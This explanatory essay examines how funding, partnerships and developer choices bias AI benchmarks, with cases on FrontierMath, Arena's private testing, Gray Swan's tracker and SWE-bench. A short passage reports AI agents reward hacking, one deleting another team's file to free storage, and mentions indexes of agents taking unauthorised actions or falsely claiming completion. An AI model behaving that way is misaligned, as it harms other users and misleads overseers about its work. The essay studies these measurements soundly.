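If Larkfield pays, it would like the evaluation to test plain harmful requests, which Heron handles well, and not jailbreaks. It would like a pass mark of 85%, because Heron scored 87%. It would want a good report published on launch day and a bad one some weeks later, and it would prefer the phrase "room for improvement" to "fails about one time in eight". Larkfield needn't ask for any of this, because a university that hopes for another contract can guess what it wants.

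The university could instead sell subscriptions to businesses that are choosing a model. Subscribers want accurate results, but mainly about risks to themselves, so the tests will focus more on data leaks than on nerve agents. They also want results soon after each launch, which leaves less time for careful work. And they may want the results kept private, in which case the benchmark would put no public pressure on Larkfield. *There is no free benchmark* (Guha, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford-led analysis of who could test AI tools for lawyers, points out that a law firm gains from knowing which tool is best only while its competitors don't know.

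A foundation's grant avoids both problems, but the foundation decides which subjects get money. A foundation worried about human extinction will probably fund tests for biological weapons before tests for defamation. Donors can also have ties to the industry. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund the charities behind many evaluators, while staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Fortune (2026) reported that a new audit institute led by Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, had taken donations from an AI insurance company and from current and former non-executive employees of leading developers. Brundage takes the employees' gifts as a sign that insiders want more accountability. Donors might hope for reassuring results if they own shares in a developer, or for alarming ones if they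 fear AI.

Government-funded evaluators take no fees from companies, but ministers set their priorities and can cut their budgets. A government negotiating with Larkfield over a data centre might prefer to publish a bad result for the company after the deal. Guha and colleagues think public bodies have the best mandate for choosing representative tests and covering the whole market, but often lack the technical skill to build the tests.

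Companies can also fund evaluations jointly through an industry consortium. Each member wants to rank first, so each has a reason to stop the others from biasing the ranking. But all of them would like a test that none fails badly, so a consortium's ranking is probably more trustworthy than its pass mark. Guha and colleagues add that members who contribute more may get more influence over the design. This could happen at MLCommons, whose working group includes developers' staff, but it publishes its grading rules, so outsiders can at least judge whether a grade of "Good" is justified.

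### How small choices change a result

A funder can get a better score without falsifying anything, by influencing the choices that affect what a benchmark finds. Guha and colleagues list six of these choices: the task, the sample of questions, how to run the test, what to measure, which systems to include and how much to publish.

A tool's measured error rate depends on which questions are in the test. Academics found that a legal research tool from Thomson Reuters made things up on 33% of their questions, and the company replied that its own tests gave an error rate of about 10%. Both figures could be right. If a tool errs on 2% of easy questions and 40% of hard ones (rates invented for illustration), its overall error rate will be 10% when about a fifth of the questions are hard and 33% when about four-fifths are. Thomson Reuters hadn't published its questions, so nobody outside the company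 could tell whether a difference in difficulty explained the gap.

Paxton AI, another legal technology company, advertised accuracy of more than 94% on a "Stanford Hallucination Benchmark". The task was to say whether one court case had explicitly overruled another. Guha and colleagues note that a crude program that looks only at which words appear gets a nearly perfect score. The claim was true, but the task was too easy for the score to show much about the product.

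The study concludes that organisations with the resources to test well usually have conflicts of interest, while those people would trust usually lack the money or skill. Even academics find it hard to avoid ties to industry. The article discloses that one of the study's researchers advises AI companies and is a partner in an investment firm.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

The best-documented case of a funder's influence concerns FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems announced in November 2024 by the non-profit research group Epoch AI. More than 60 mathematicians contributed, and many people assumed that no AI company could see the questions. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored just over 25%. Earlier models had scored less than 2%, according to Fortune (2025). The same day, Epoch released a revised version of its paper in which it thanked OpenAI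 for its support.

In January, a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that contributors hadn't known who was paying. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned the 300 core problems and owned them, and it had the solutions to all but a planned holdout of 50. Epoch could test any model and publish the results but needed OpenAI's permission to show the questions to anyone else.

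Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to name it as the sponsor. Epoch asked before the November announcement but got permission only shortly before the o3 launch. OpenAI therefore controlled when the public learned of its role, and most people who heard about OpenAI's record didn't know that the company owned the test. Epoch shared the blame, because its contract let it tell contributors that an AI company was paying, but it had told only some of them.

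None of this shows that OpenAI cheated. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Critics on LessWrong replied that a company could still benefit by running experimental models on the problems and keeping whichever changes raised the score. The Decoder reported that Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed the result but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had tested o3 on the holdout set, which Epoch was still developing. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%. The lower score doesn't settle the matter, because OpenAI had demonstrated a different version in December, and the computing budget and problem set may also have differed.

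The holdout is a useful but weak check. On 50 problems, a score of 25% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, so the check could detect only a large advantage on the other problems. OpenAI also receives the holdout's questions and could in principle pay mathematicians to solve them.

In *What is Epoch?* (June 2025), Epoch AI admitted that OpenAI's exclusive access had reduced confidence in OpenAI's FrontierMath scores. It promised that for future benchmarks it would keep ownership, give AI companies equitable access and name the funders before release. A later project, *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, follows these rules, and any company can pay to use its solution-checking programs on the same terms. However, after a June 2026 revision of the original benchmark that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, Epoch AI still reported that OpenAI had exclusive access to part of it.

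Epoch's finances probably protect its independence better now. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists about $48 million in grants since 2022 from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation, nearly half of it in October 2026. With that support, Epoch could probably afford to lose OpenAI as a client. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI have all hired it for projects, including a 2026 audit of FrontierMath's data for OpenAI. Epoch also invests some of its money in AI and chip stocks, so it has a small stake in the industry's success whoever its clients are.

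### Artificial Analysis and its partners

A partner can influence a benchmark without owning it. Artificial Analysis launched its Safety Index alongside a taxonomy of the risks that AI models pose to businesses. It developed the taxonomy with Nvidia and Microsoft, which both build models, and with support from at least 24 other organisations. Some of these, including AI21, Naver and Reflection, also build models, and others sell security software. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google aren't among them, though Microsoft is a longtime investor in OpenAI.

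The partners advised on which harms to cover, and they could have the most influence there. The first version covers subjects such as help with weapons and leaves sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them when they're wrong) and dark patterns (tricks that steer users towards choices they wouldn't otherwise make) for later. Companies can profit from both, for example because flattered users may come back more often, so a developer would probably prefer to have its model graded on whether it helps terrorists than on either of these.

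Artificial Analysis has a reasonable explanation for leaving sycophancy and dark patterns out of its index: it wanted to start with harms that nearly everyone condemns. At least one design choice also goes against the interest of a partner, Nvidia, because testing open-weight models without safety filters can only hurt the scores of its open Nemotron models. Suspicion of partner influence would be stronger if the index still omitted sycophancy and dark patterns in a year or two, since another company already publishes results for both.

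### Gray Swan's tracker

Gray Swan tests AI systems and sells ways to secure them. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* appeared on 1 December 2026, the same day as the Safety Index. The two projects aren't entirely separate, because Gray Swan was also one of the supporters of Artificial Analysis's taxonomy. The tracker has 17 benchmarks, reports on 78 models and covers nine risk areas, including chemical weapons, biological weapons and loss of control over AI agents. Gray Swan's researchers write the tests, run new models on them and keep the questions private.

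One benchmark measures *reward hacking*, in which an agent cheats to complete a task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free space in shared file storage and deleted a file another team was using. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

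Gray Swan, which publishes the tracker, has had ties to both winning companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, though the headline of Whitehead (2026), *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, calls the tracker independent. Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, joined OpenAI's board in August 2024 and later chaired its safety and security committee. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it used a benchmark that Gray Swan had developed and run, which shows a working relationship but not who paid for it. Either tie could be a current conflict, depending on whether Kolter still holds those posts and which developers are now paying clients. The independence policy that Gray Swan publishes with the tracker may cover both points.

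These ties don't make the results wrong, and some evidence supports those results. FAR.AI also found OpenAI's and Anthropic's models much harder to break than Google's and xAI's, although it tested resistance to jailbreaks rather than cheating. Gray Swan also runs public contests in which outsiders attack models without knowing which is which, so they couldn't have gone easy on OpenAI's. In November, 4,508 people took part, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest of 24 models to break.

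A less obvious conflict is that Gray Swan sells protection for models it also grades, so it gains when the ordinary version of a model looks weak and the protected version looks strong. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest model to break in the same contest. On 2 December, Gray Swan added results for a version labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet" to its benchmark on prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads). Gray Swan has used the name Cygnet for its own line of hardened models, so it presumably hardened this version itself. It would be better for somebody else to test the protected version.

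### What would show bias

To show that Gray Swan's ties to AI companies bias its results, critics would need evidence that those companies' models do better on its tests than on comparable tests elsewhere. Suppose OpenAI's models beat Google's by ten points on Gray Swan's benchmarks. If they also win by nine points on tests from evaluators with no connection to OpenAI, the ties probably made little difference. If they lose by two points on those tests, the twelve-point swing needs an explanation. The cause might still be something other than bias, because two tests of "safety" often measure different things.

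The same method would work for FrontierMath. A lower score on the holdout could just mean that the holdout is harder, so it is more useful to compare how far each developer's scores fall. If OpenAI's models drop 15 points on the holdout and its rivals' models drop 3, access to the solutions probably helped OpenAI.

Readers can't detect every kind of funder influence from scores. They would need the drafts to see whether a funder softened the wording or removed a test, and each test's completion date to see whether the funder delayed bad news. Evaluators could publish these dates with almost no effort. Registering the tests and pass marks before seeing any results would also make it harder to change them quietly.

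### The argument about hired referees

Some proposals for governing AI would have developers hire private organisations to certify their safety, under a government licence. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, argues that this would make certification lenient. (Weil, a law professor, wrote in July that California's version had failed, but CalMatters' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that the governor signed a law on such organisations in September.) The argument has four premises:

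- Developers choose and pay the organisations that assess them.
- Those organisations compete with each other and want repeat business.
- A developer that shops around can find a lenient one.
- The penalties for leniency are too weak to outweigh the extra business.

If all four are true, standards across the market can fall even when every evaluator is honest. Suppose half the market goes to strict evaluators and half to lenient ones, and each year 30% of the strict evaluators' clients switch to lenient ones. After five years, the strict evaluators have about 8% of the market, although no evaluator has lowered its standards. Weil compares this to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which competed for the business of the firms whose securities they rated.

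In much of today's benchmarking, developers don't choose who evaluates them. Larkfield can't stop the Future of Life Institute from grading it or anyone with an account from testing Heron. But it can choose who tests a model before release, so even evaluators who take no money may compete for access. Under *random assignment*, a public body would draw an evaluator from an approved list, and Larkfield would have to give it access and pay a standard fee. Larkfield couldn't then seek out a lenient evaluator, and a lenient report wouldn't win the evaluator more work from Larkfield. But few organisations can test a leading model well, and a random draw might send a cyber specialist to assess biological risks. Drawing separately within each speciality would help, if each had enough evaluators.

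*Pooled funding* weakens the desire for repeat business. If ten developers contribute equally to a fund that pays the university, Larkfield can threaten to withdraw only a tenth of the budget. If contributions are compulsory, it can't withdraw any of it. But a pool that the developers control is a consortium, with the same shared interest in an easy pass mark, so somebody else has to run it. Larkfield could also still withdraw the university's access.

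*Disclosure* leaves the incentives in place but lets readers allow for them, provided evaluators disclose the right things. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026), an open letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies, asked that developers not own evaluators, do other significant business with them or make payment depend on the findings. Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) found gaps in the forum's more detailed standard. Under that standard, evaluators must say whether staff currently work for the developer or a direct competitor, but not whether they recently left or have applied for a job there. One member of METR's team for the Anthropic study was discussing a job with Anthropic, yet METR could correctly answer "No". Bak-Coleman took this from METR's own disclosures, which went beyond what the form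 required.

An AI developer's competitor can also hold a stake in its evaluator. OpenAI chose Goodfire as an embedded assessor in November 2026, and Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before. If Anthropic still holds the stake, Goodfire might have a reason to be too harsh on OpenAI. The forum's standard would require Goodfire to disclose the stake but wouldn't bar it from assessing OpenAI.

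When a developer hires its own evaluators, the most useful disclosure would be a list of every evaluator it had approached, hired or dropped. If readers learned that Larkfield had dismissed two evaluators before a third praised Heron, they would have reason to give that praise less weight.

*Reputation* affects whether leniency is profitable. Weil concedes that fear of disgrace, or of losing a licence, gives evaluators some reason to be rigorous, but expects pressure from developers to overwhelm it. Whether it does seems to depend on how quickly mistakes come to light. Suppose a lenient report protects a contract worth £10 million. If the leniency has an even chance of being exposed, an evaluator that cares only about money will stay honest as long as its good name is worth more than £20 million. If the chance is 1%, its good name would have to be worth more than £1 billion. Reputation should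 therefore keep evaluators honest fairly well on refusal rates, which other testers can check within days, but badly on the risk of a rare catastrophe. Epoch changed its rules within months of the facts about FrontierMath becoming public, which fits this pattern. Partnership on AI, a non-profit group, recommends public registers of evaluators and published disciplinary decisions, which would make exposure more likely and more damaging.

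For reputation to keep evaluators strict, buyers must also reward strictness. Brundage told Fortune that large businesses might demand audits before they buy AI models, and such buyers would have little use for a certificate from an evaluator known to be lenient. Weil doubts that customers will demand enough safety when much of the danger falls on other people.

Weil's remedy is to make developers carry liability insurance. An insurer has to pay claims if it underestimates the risk and loses the client if it overestimates it, so it has a strong reason to want accurate tests. It could hire the evaluators, who would then answer to a company that loses money if they are wrong. This incentive disappears for disasters too large for any insurer to cover, such as COVID-19, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Weil accepts that for such risks an insurer would have no more at stake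 than a paid auditor. Weil therefore wants insurers to publish their risk assessments and be liable for false ones, and the government to keep overseeing the risks that premiums don't cover.

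## How developers select, optimise and advertise benchmark scores

Even a fully independent evaluator can't control how developers prepare for its test or which results they advertise. A higher score may mean that the product has improved, or only that its developer has become better at getting high scores.

Suppose Heron refuses 87% of the university's harmful requests, but only 80% of new requests that other people wrote in other styles. Larkfield could advertise a higher figure in four ways.

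| What Larkfield does | Advertised score | Refusals on fresh requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87% | 80% |
| Improves the model, with a filter that catches harmful answers however the user phrases the request | 93% | 88% |
| Trains Heron on requests that resemble the test | 97% | 81% |
| Tests 27 equally good versions and publishes the best score | 89% | 80% |
| Advertises a different test, on which Heron happens to do well | 94% | 80% |

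These figures are invented, except for the 89%, which is calculated below. Only the filter makes Heron much safer, but two of the other methods produce a higher advertised score.

### The best of 27

Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard now called Arena, ranks models by blind comparison. A visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer. A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into scores, and the gap between two scores predicts how often one model will beat the other:

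P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A)/400))

A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time, and one with a 20-point lead about 53%.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed two million of these contests and found that some developers tested several unreleased versions of a model under anonymous labels. These developers could then publish the best result and keep the rest private. Meta tested 27 versions in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, plus another 16 on Arena's separate leaderboard for images. Google tested 10. The researchers found no academic laboratory doing the same.

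Private testing raises the published score even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose 27 versions have the same true score and their measured scores differ only by luck, following a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If Φ(x) is the chance that one version scores less than x standard deviations above the true level, the chance that all 27 do is Φ(x)^27. This reaches one half at x = 1.95, and the average for the best version is slightly higher:

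expected best score ≈ true score + 2.0σ

Most of the advantage comes from the first few attempts. The best of two versions gains 0.56σ on average, the best of ten 1.54σ and the best of 50 only 2.25σ. If Larkfield tests each version on a new random set of 1,000 requests, σ for Heron is about one percentage point, so the best of 27 would score about 89%.

On Arena, σ falls as the number of votes rises. With 1,000 votes between evenly matched models, σ is about 11 points, so the best of 27 would score about 22 points too high. With 3,000 votes, it would score about 13 points too high.

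Singh and colleagues also tried this on the real leaderboard. They entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. This is true, but it doesn't answer the objection that a company can benefit from the noise if it is allowed to hide the lower score and keep the higher one.

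Arena had a better case about the size of the effect. The study gives the simulated gain as about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena objected that the result depended on how widely the researchers had chosen to spread the simulated scores. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 points from the formula above.

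However, developers rarely test identical copies. Suppose the true scores of the 27 versions vary with a standard deviation of 15 points, and luck adds random variation with a standard deviation of 10. The winning version would then score about 36 points above the average version, with 25 points from real quality and 11 from luck. Arena argues that helping developers find their best model is a benefit, and voters would prefer this version. But a rival that entered only one version would get neither advantage, so the ranking would partly reflect how many versions each developer tested.

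Arena and the researchers also disagree about whether all developers had the same chance to test multiple versions. Arena says it published its testing rules in March 2024 and that any developer could enter as many versions as Arena's systems could handle. It also says it helped Cohere, the AI company where several of the researchers work, test nine unreleased models in early 2025. The researchers disclose that Cohere competes on the leaderboard and say its private entries on the main leaderboard were part of their experiment. Arena promised to state explicitly that developers may test several versions, which suggests the earlier rules hadn't made this clear.

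Meta also entered an experimental version of Llama 4 on the leaderboard, customised to appeal to voters, that differed from the model it released for download. Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). *The Benchmark Trap* quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks. If so, no single publicly available model would have matched all the advertised scores.

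### What Arena changed

Arena has since tightened several rules. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in September 2025 Arena began marking a model's score as "preliminary" if the developer had tested the model anonymously before release. The label stays until enough new votes arrive. New votes reduce the effect of luck on the score, so a lucky 22-point gain on 1,000 votes would shrink to about 7 points after another 2,000.

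Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires developers to confirm in writing that any model they let Arena's visitors use early is identical to the one they will release. Arena removes the model if the two differ. It also keeps a public list of retired models, which addresses another criticism in the study. The April version of the policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), said that developers could choose the standing instructions for their public models, but the current version omits that sentence.

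Singh and colleagues also asked Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit each developer to perhaps three private versions at a time. Arena has adopted neither proposal. Developers can still test several versions, receive the results privately and withdraw a version before testing ends. The "preliminary" label is a reasonable compromise for readers willing to wait, but luck inflates scores most on launch day, when a new model gets most of its publicity.

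Private tests also give developers data, because Arena shares the conversations with them. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data on Arena and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. They also trained otherwise similar models with different amounts of Arena data. Raising its share of the training mix from zero to 70% increased the win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but brought little benefit on other tasks.

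Arena replied that ArenaHard uses only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the experiment didn't show any gain with human voters. The researchers note that ArenaHard's rankings correlate closely with Arena's. That correlation might not hold for models trained specifically on Arena's data, so the size of the advantage on the real leaderboard is uncertain. Still, training towards a test would be expected to bring no benefit elsewhere, as the experiment found.

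### Changing the test settings

Developers can also change a score by changing how they run the test. The coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model's code solves 500 real software problems. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic used 489 of the problems and gave the model a planning tool. For Claude 4, it used all 500, removed the tool and turned the model's reasoning off. For Claude Opus 4.6, it turned reasoning on and averaged 25 runs, and for Opus 4.7 it averaged five runs at maximum reasoning effort. From o3-mini onwards, OpenAI used 477 problems, so its scores weren't directly comparable with Anthropic's.

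These changes aren't equally important. Averaging more runs makes a score steadier without raising it on average, while turning reasoning on probably raises it. Leaving out problems can matter more than it appears to. A model that solves 80% of 477 problems has solved about 382. On the full set of 500, it would score 76% if it failed the other 23 and 81% if it solved them all. A three-point lead over a competitor could therefore come entirely from the missing problems.

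None of this has to be deliberate. If some runs crash in the week before a launch, the developer may average only the ones that worked to avoid delaying the release. Readers usually see the scores side by side in one chart, and few check the footnotes.

OpenAI eventually stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that all the models OpenAI checked had seen some of the problems and solutions during training. OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected this exposure, and advised other developers to stop reporting them too. Models can therefore learn a public test even when developers don't intend to train them on it.

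An outside evaluator can test models under the same settings. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a fixed environment with no internet access, from which Epoch removes later records that might contain the human solutions. Epoch also keeps a dated log of changes and says whether it expects each one to affect existing scores. Readers can therefore compare two models without wondering whether one had better tools, although a model may still have learned solutions in training.

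### Choosing which results to publish

A developer can mislead readers without changing any test, by publishing only some of its results. Suppose Heron and a rival model are equally good, and Larkfield runs 20 benchmarks on both. Heron will lead on about ten by chance. Larkfield can announce that Heron leads on those ten, and the rival's developer can announce that its model leads on the others. *GardenBench* (2026) describes how developers can leave out weak results, and adds that outside researchers have sometimes measured lower scores than the developers reported.

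A missing score doesn't prove that a model did badly, though. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no results on MMLU and MATH-500, two older tests that the best models have nearly mastered. It is sensible to leave out a saturated test, and developers may skip others because of their cost.

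Developers have the opposite incentive in tests of dangerous abilities, because a low score looks better. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examines how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reported tests of chemical and biological knowledge in spring 2025. It uses a published checklist of what an outsider needs to interpret such results.

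A test's format can affect whether a new model appears more capable than an older one. OpenAI tested o3 on laboratory problems in virology, using multiple-choice questions with one correct answer each. o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1, so the new model seemed no more dangerous. When the test's makers later required models to pick out every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had disclosed the format it used, and the makers hadn't yet published their recommended one, so OpenAI wasn't hiding an unwelcome result. But readers of its report would have missed a real increase in ability.

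Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. Somebody worried about biological weapons learns much more from this comparison than from Gemini's improvement over earlier models.

None of the three reports gave an example question, fully described how the testers had tried to draw out the model's abilities, or specified what evidence would overturn the company's conclusions. These were among the most detailed reports available at the time. But most of the checklist's items appeared in at least one of the three, so each company could improve a good deal just by copying the other two.

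### How often companies report safety results

Companies publish capability results much more consistently than comparable safety results. Stanford HAI checked whether the developers of seven prominent models had reported results on nine capability benchmarks and nine responsible-AI benchmarks. Its tables show 36 of 63 possible results for capability but only 5 of 63 for responsible AI, three of which were for Claude Opus 4.5.

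Those numbers overstate the gap, because companies run many internal safety tests and describe some of them in their own reports. But these results can't support a ranking if every company uses a different test.

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined a wider set of subjects, including bias, privacy and environmental impact. It scored each source from 0 to 3 on level of detail. Developers' own reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations 2.64. Part of this gap exists because the researchers found outside evaluations by searching for work on these subjects, so studies that didn't cover them rarely entered the sample. Developers' reports were included even if they covered none of the subjects.

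In the study's interviews, one employee of a for-profit developer said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said that companies don't report environmental effects because they don't want to look bad. A third interviewee said that businesses pay attention to toxic content because, unlike bias, it is an obvious threat to their reputation. There were only ten interviews, but they suggest that companies respond mainly to the scores that customers and critics notice.

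### When measured work crowds out the rest

A safety benchmark could make a product less safe overall, even if nobody cheats, by drawing work away from risks it doesn't measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) make the general argument in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. When an employee divides limited attention among several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them, rewarding the measured tasks leads the employee to neglect the others. In their best-known example, teachers whose pay depends on test scores may spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, and pupils could be better off if the school paid a fixed wage.

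Suppose Larkfield has 100 weeks of staff time for safety. It can spend x weeks on single harmful requests, which the university tests, and y weeks on harms that build up over a long conversation, which nobody tests. Each kind of work brings diminishing returns:

safety = 10√x + 10√y

Without a ranking, Larkfield's staff split their time evenly between the two tasks, and safety is about 71 on each, or about 141 in total. After the university publishes a ranking, managers assign 90 weeks to the measured task and 10 to the other. Safety on the measured task rises by about a third, to 95, but safety on the other falls to 32. Heron's total safety drops by about 11%, to about 126, although the university sees a large improvement on the task it measures.

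The result changes if the ranking leads Larkfield to spend more time on safety overall. At the same 90:10 split, total safety returns to 141 once the budget reaches 125 weeks, and any larger budget is a net gain. A ranking that distorts priorities can therefore still do some good if it adds enough new effort. Nobody seems to have measured whether safety rankings increase companies' safety budgets or mainly redirect them.

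The argument also depends on the assumption that the two kinds of work compete. A filter that checks every answer might reduce both harms. If it did, rewarding work on one harm would also help reduce the other. The argument is strongest for kinds of work that overlap little, such as writing refusals for a chatbot and securing the files that contain a model.

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest two remedies besides better measurement. An employer can give the measured and unmeasured tasks to different people. For Larkfield, this would mean a protected budget for risks that no benchmark covers. The employer can also weaken the rewards for competing tasks. At most AI companies, the main competing task is making models more capable, so a bonus for beating a capability benchmark could harm safety more than a narrow safety ranking would.

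### Racing on safety and on capability

A safety ranking leads companies to compete on safety only if a higher place is worth more to them than it costs. Suppose a safety upgrade would delay Larkfield's model, Heron, by a month. Competitors would overtake Larkfield on the capability leaderboards, costing it £20 million in sales, while a better safety ranking would bring in £4 million. Larkfield would launch without the upgrade. If the upgrade caused no delay and cost £1 million, Larkfield would make it.

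A safety ranking with a modest audience can therefore give a company enough reason to make easy improvements, but not ones that slow it down. This fits the retreat from pause commitments, since pausing slows a company down more than almost any other safety measure.

Competition on a safety benchmark also has to reward improvements in safety. If the benchmark's scores mostly rise with general capability, developers competing for the top rank are mostly competing on capability.

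Capability rankings have so far had a much bigger audience. Stanford HAI found that the public platforms that shape opinion, including Arena, Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI, mostly tested reasoning, coding, mathematics and image handling. This has begun to change. According to its *Product Changelog*, Arena launched an Alignment Index in October 2026 that measures how often AI agents take unauthorised actions, attribute things falsely or pretend to have finished a task. Artificial Analysis followed in December with its Safety Index.

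It is too early to know whether these indexes will affect developers. They are probably most likely to do so when the leading models are nearly tied on capability, because customers can then choose the safer model without giving up much performance.

### The case against rivalry and the case for it

*The Benchmark Trap* makes the broadest objection to competition for benchmark scores. As AI systems become more expensive to build, the rewards for a record score go increasingly to a few wealthy laboratories. The paper argues that this can be unjust even if every participant behaves defensibly, because the harm comes from the combined effect of normal practices. If so, punishing companies that cheat would not solve most of the problem.

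In the Issues in Science and Technology essay *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco argue that any fixed measure becomes less reliable once developers optimise for it, and that AI makes this worse because benchmark results can feed directly into training. They recommend using several measures that constrain each other, giving every evaluation framework an expiry date, and continuing to check whether scores match real-world outcomes. Using several measures helps with the Larkfield example, since adding a test of long conversations would bring managers' attention back to them. Expiry dates would make scores from different years harder to compare.

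The decline may be slower than these critics fear. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models' performance on nine benchmarks that leading developers had reported at least once with their performance on ten that they hadn't. If developers were optimising heavily for the tests they advertise, or choosing them for flattering results, models should look noticeably better on the first group. The difference was small and not statistically significant. With so few benchmarks, the comparison could have missed a moderate effect, but it is reasonable evidence against the view that advertised capability scores are mostly illusory.

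Arena's operators go further and defend optimisation itself. The Decoder quotes them as saying that if private testing helps models fit millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing". This is a fair defence of Arena, because its leaderboard is meant to measure how people vote. It doesn't apply as easily to safety, because the university's 1,000 requests only stand in for the requests that dangerous people will make.

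The best argument for visible rivalry is that weak performers can't easily claim that nobody could do better when published results show that a competitor has. FAR.AI found Grok 4.5 far easier to break than two competing models, so xAI can't plausibly blame the state of the technology. Catching up is also easier than leading, because a company can copy methods that others have published or hire people who know them. And if FAR.AI is right that attackers seek out the weakest model, improving that model protects more people than improving the strongest one by the same amount.

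Rivalry motivates the leader much less. A company that is comfortably first for safety gains almost nothing in the ranking by improving further, even if its model is still dangerous. For threats that only the most capable models pose, that company's safeguards may matter most.

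## How benchmarks enter purchasing, standards and law

A company that comes last in a safety ranking can stay there if it tolerates the bad publicity. It has less choice once a large customer, a standards body or a government adopts the test behind the ranking, because a low score can then lead to a lost contract or a fine.

### Four routes from a score to a requirement

Suppose a national health service announces it will buy only chatbots that refuse at least 95% of the university's harmful requests. Heron refuses 87%, so Larkfield loses the sale, although no law has changed. Some buyers may already set such conditions privately, but it is hard to find a documented case of a government or large company doing so with a named AI safety benchmark.

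A standards body could also adopt the test. NIST defines a documentary standard as an agreed way to carry out a technical process, developed by experts and typically approved by a recognised professional organisation. Clear examples are hard to find for AI safety benchmarks too. NIST's guidance on automated benchmarks explains how to run a test but does not choose a particular one. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* calls its draft jailbreak benchmark "a new standard", but MLCommons built the benchmark itself.

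The European Union has given benchmarks a role in its regulatory guidance. Companies that sign its code of practice for general-purpose AI normally have to bring in outside evaluators, unless their model is "similarly safe" to one that has already been shown to comply. According to the article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, that comparison rests partly on the two models' benchmark results.

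Finally, a statute can require evaluation without specifying the method. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, but lets each developer choose its own tests. Legislators have mostly taken this last approach, probably because a statute takes years to amend and a benchmark can be out of date in months.

### Testing, disclosing and passing

A law about evaluation can impose three different duties. A duty to test would require Larkfield to examine Heron for chemical-weapons risk, for example, but would let it keep the results to itself. A duty to disclose would require it to publish what it did and what it found, and if it ran no tests, it could comply by admitting so. A duty to reach a score would bar it from releasing Heron until the refusal rate reaches 95%.

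A duty to test creates work for evaluators, and a duty to disclose provides better evidence for scorecards. A duty to reach a score gives the benchmark the most power, and also gives Larkfield the strongest reason to train Heron on the style of the test.

| Rules | Testing | Disclosure | Outsiders | Score to reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Required for models with systemic risk | Mainly to the regulator | Optional | None |
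| EU code (voluntary) | Required of signatories | Mainly to the regulator | Required, with two exceptions | None |
| California SB 53 | As the company's own framework provides | Framework and summaries of risk assessments | Company must describe how it uses them | None |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California, in more detail | As in California | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in California, plus an audit report | Yearly compliance audit from 2028 | None |

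### What the European Union asks for

Article 55 of the AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. Their developers must evaluate them using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and carry out and document adversarial testing. The Act doesn't name a benchmark or a pass mark, and it lets developers do the testing themselves.

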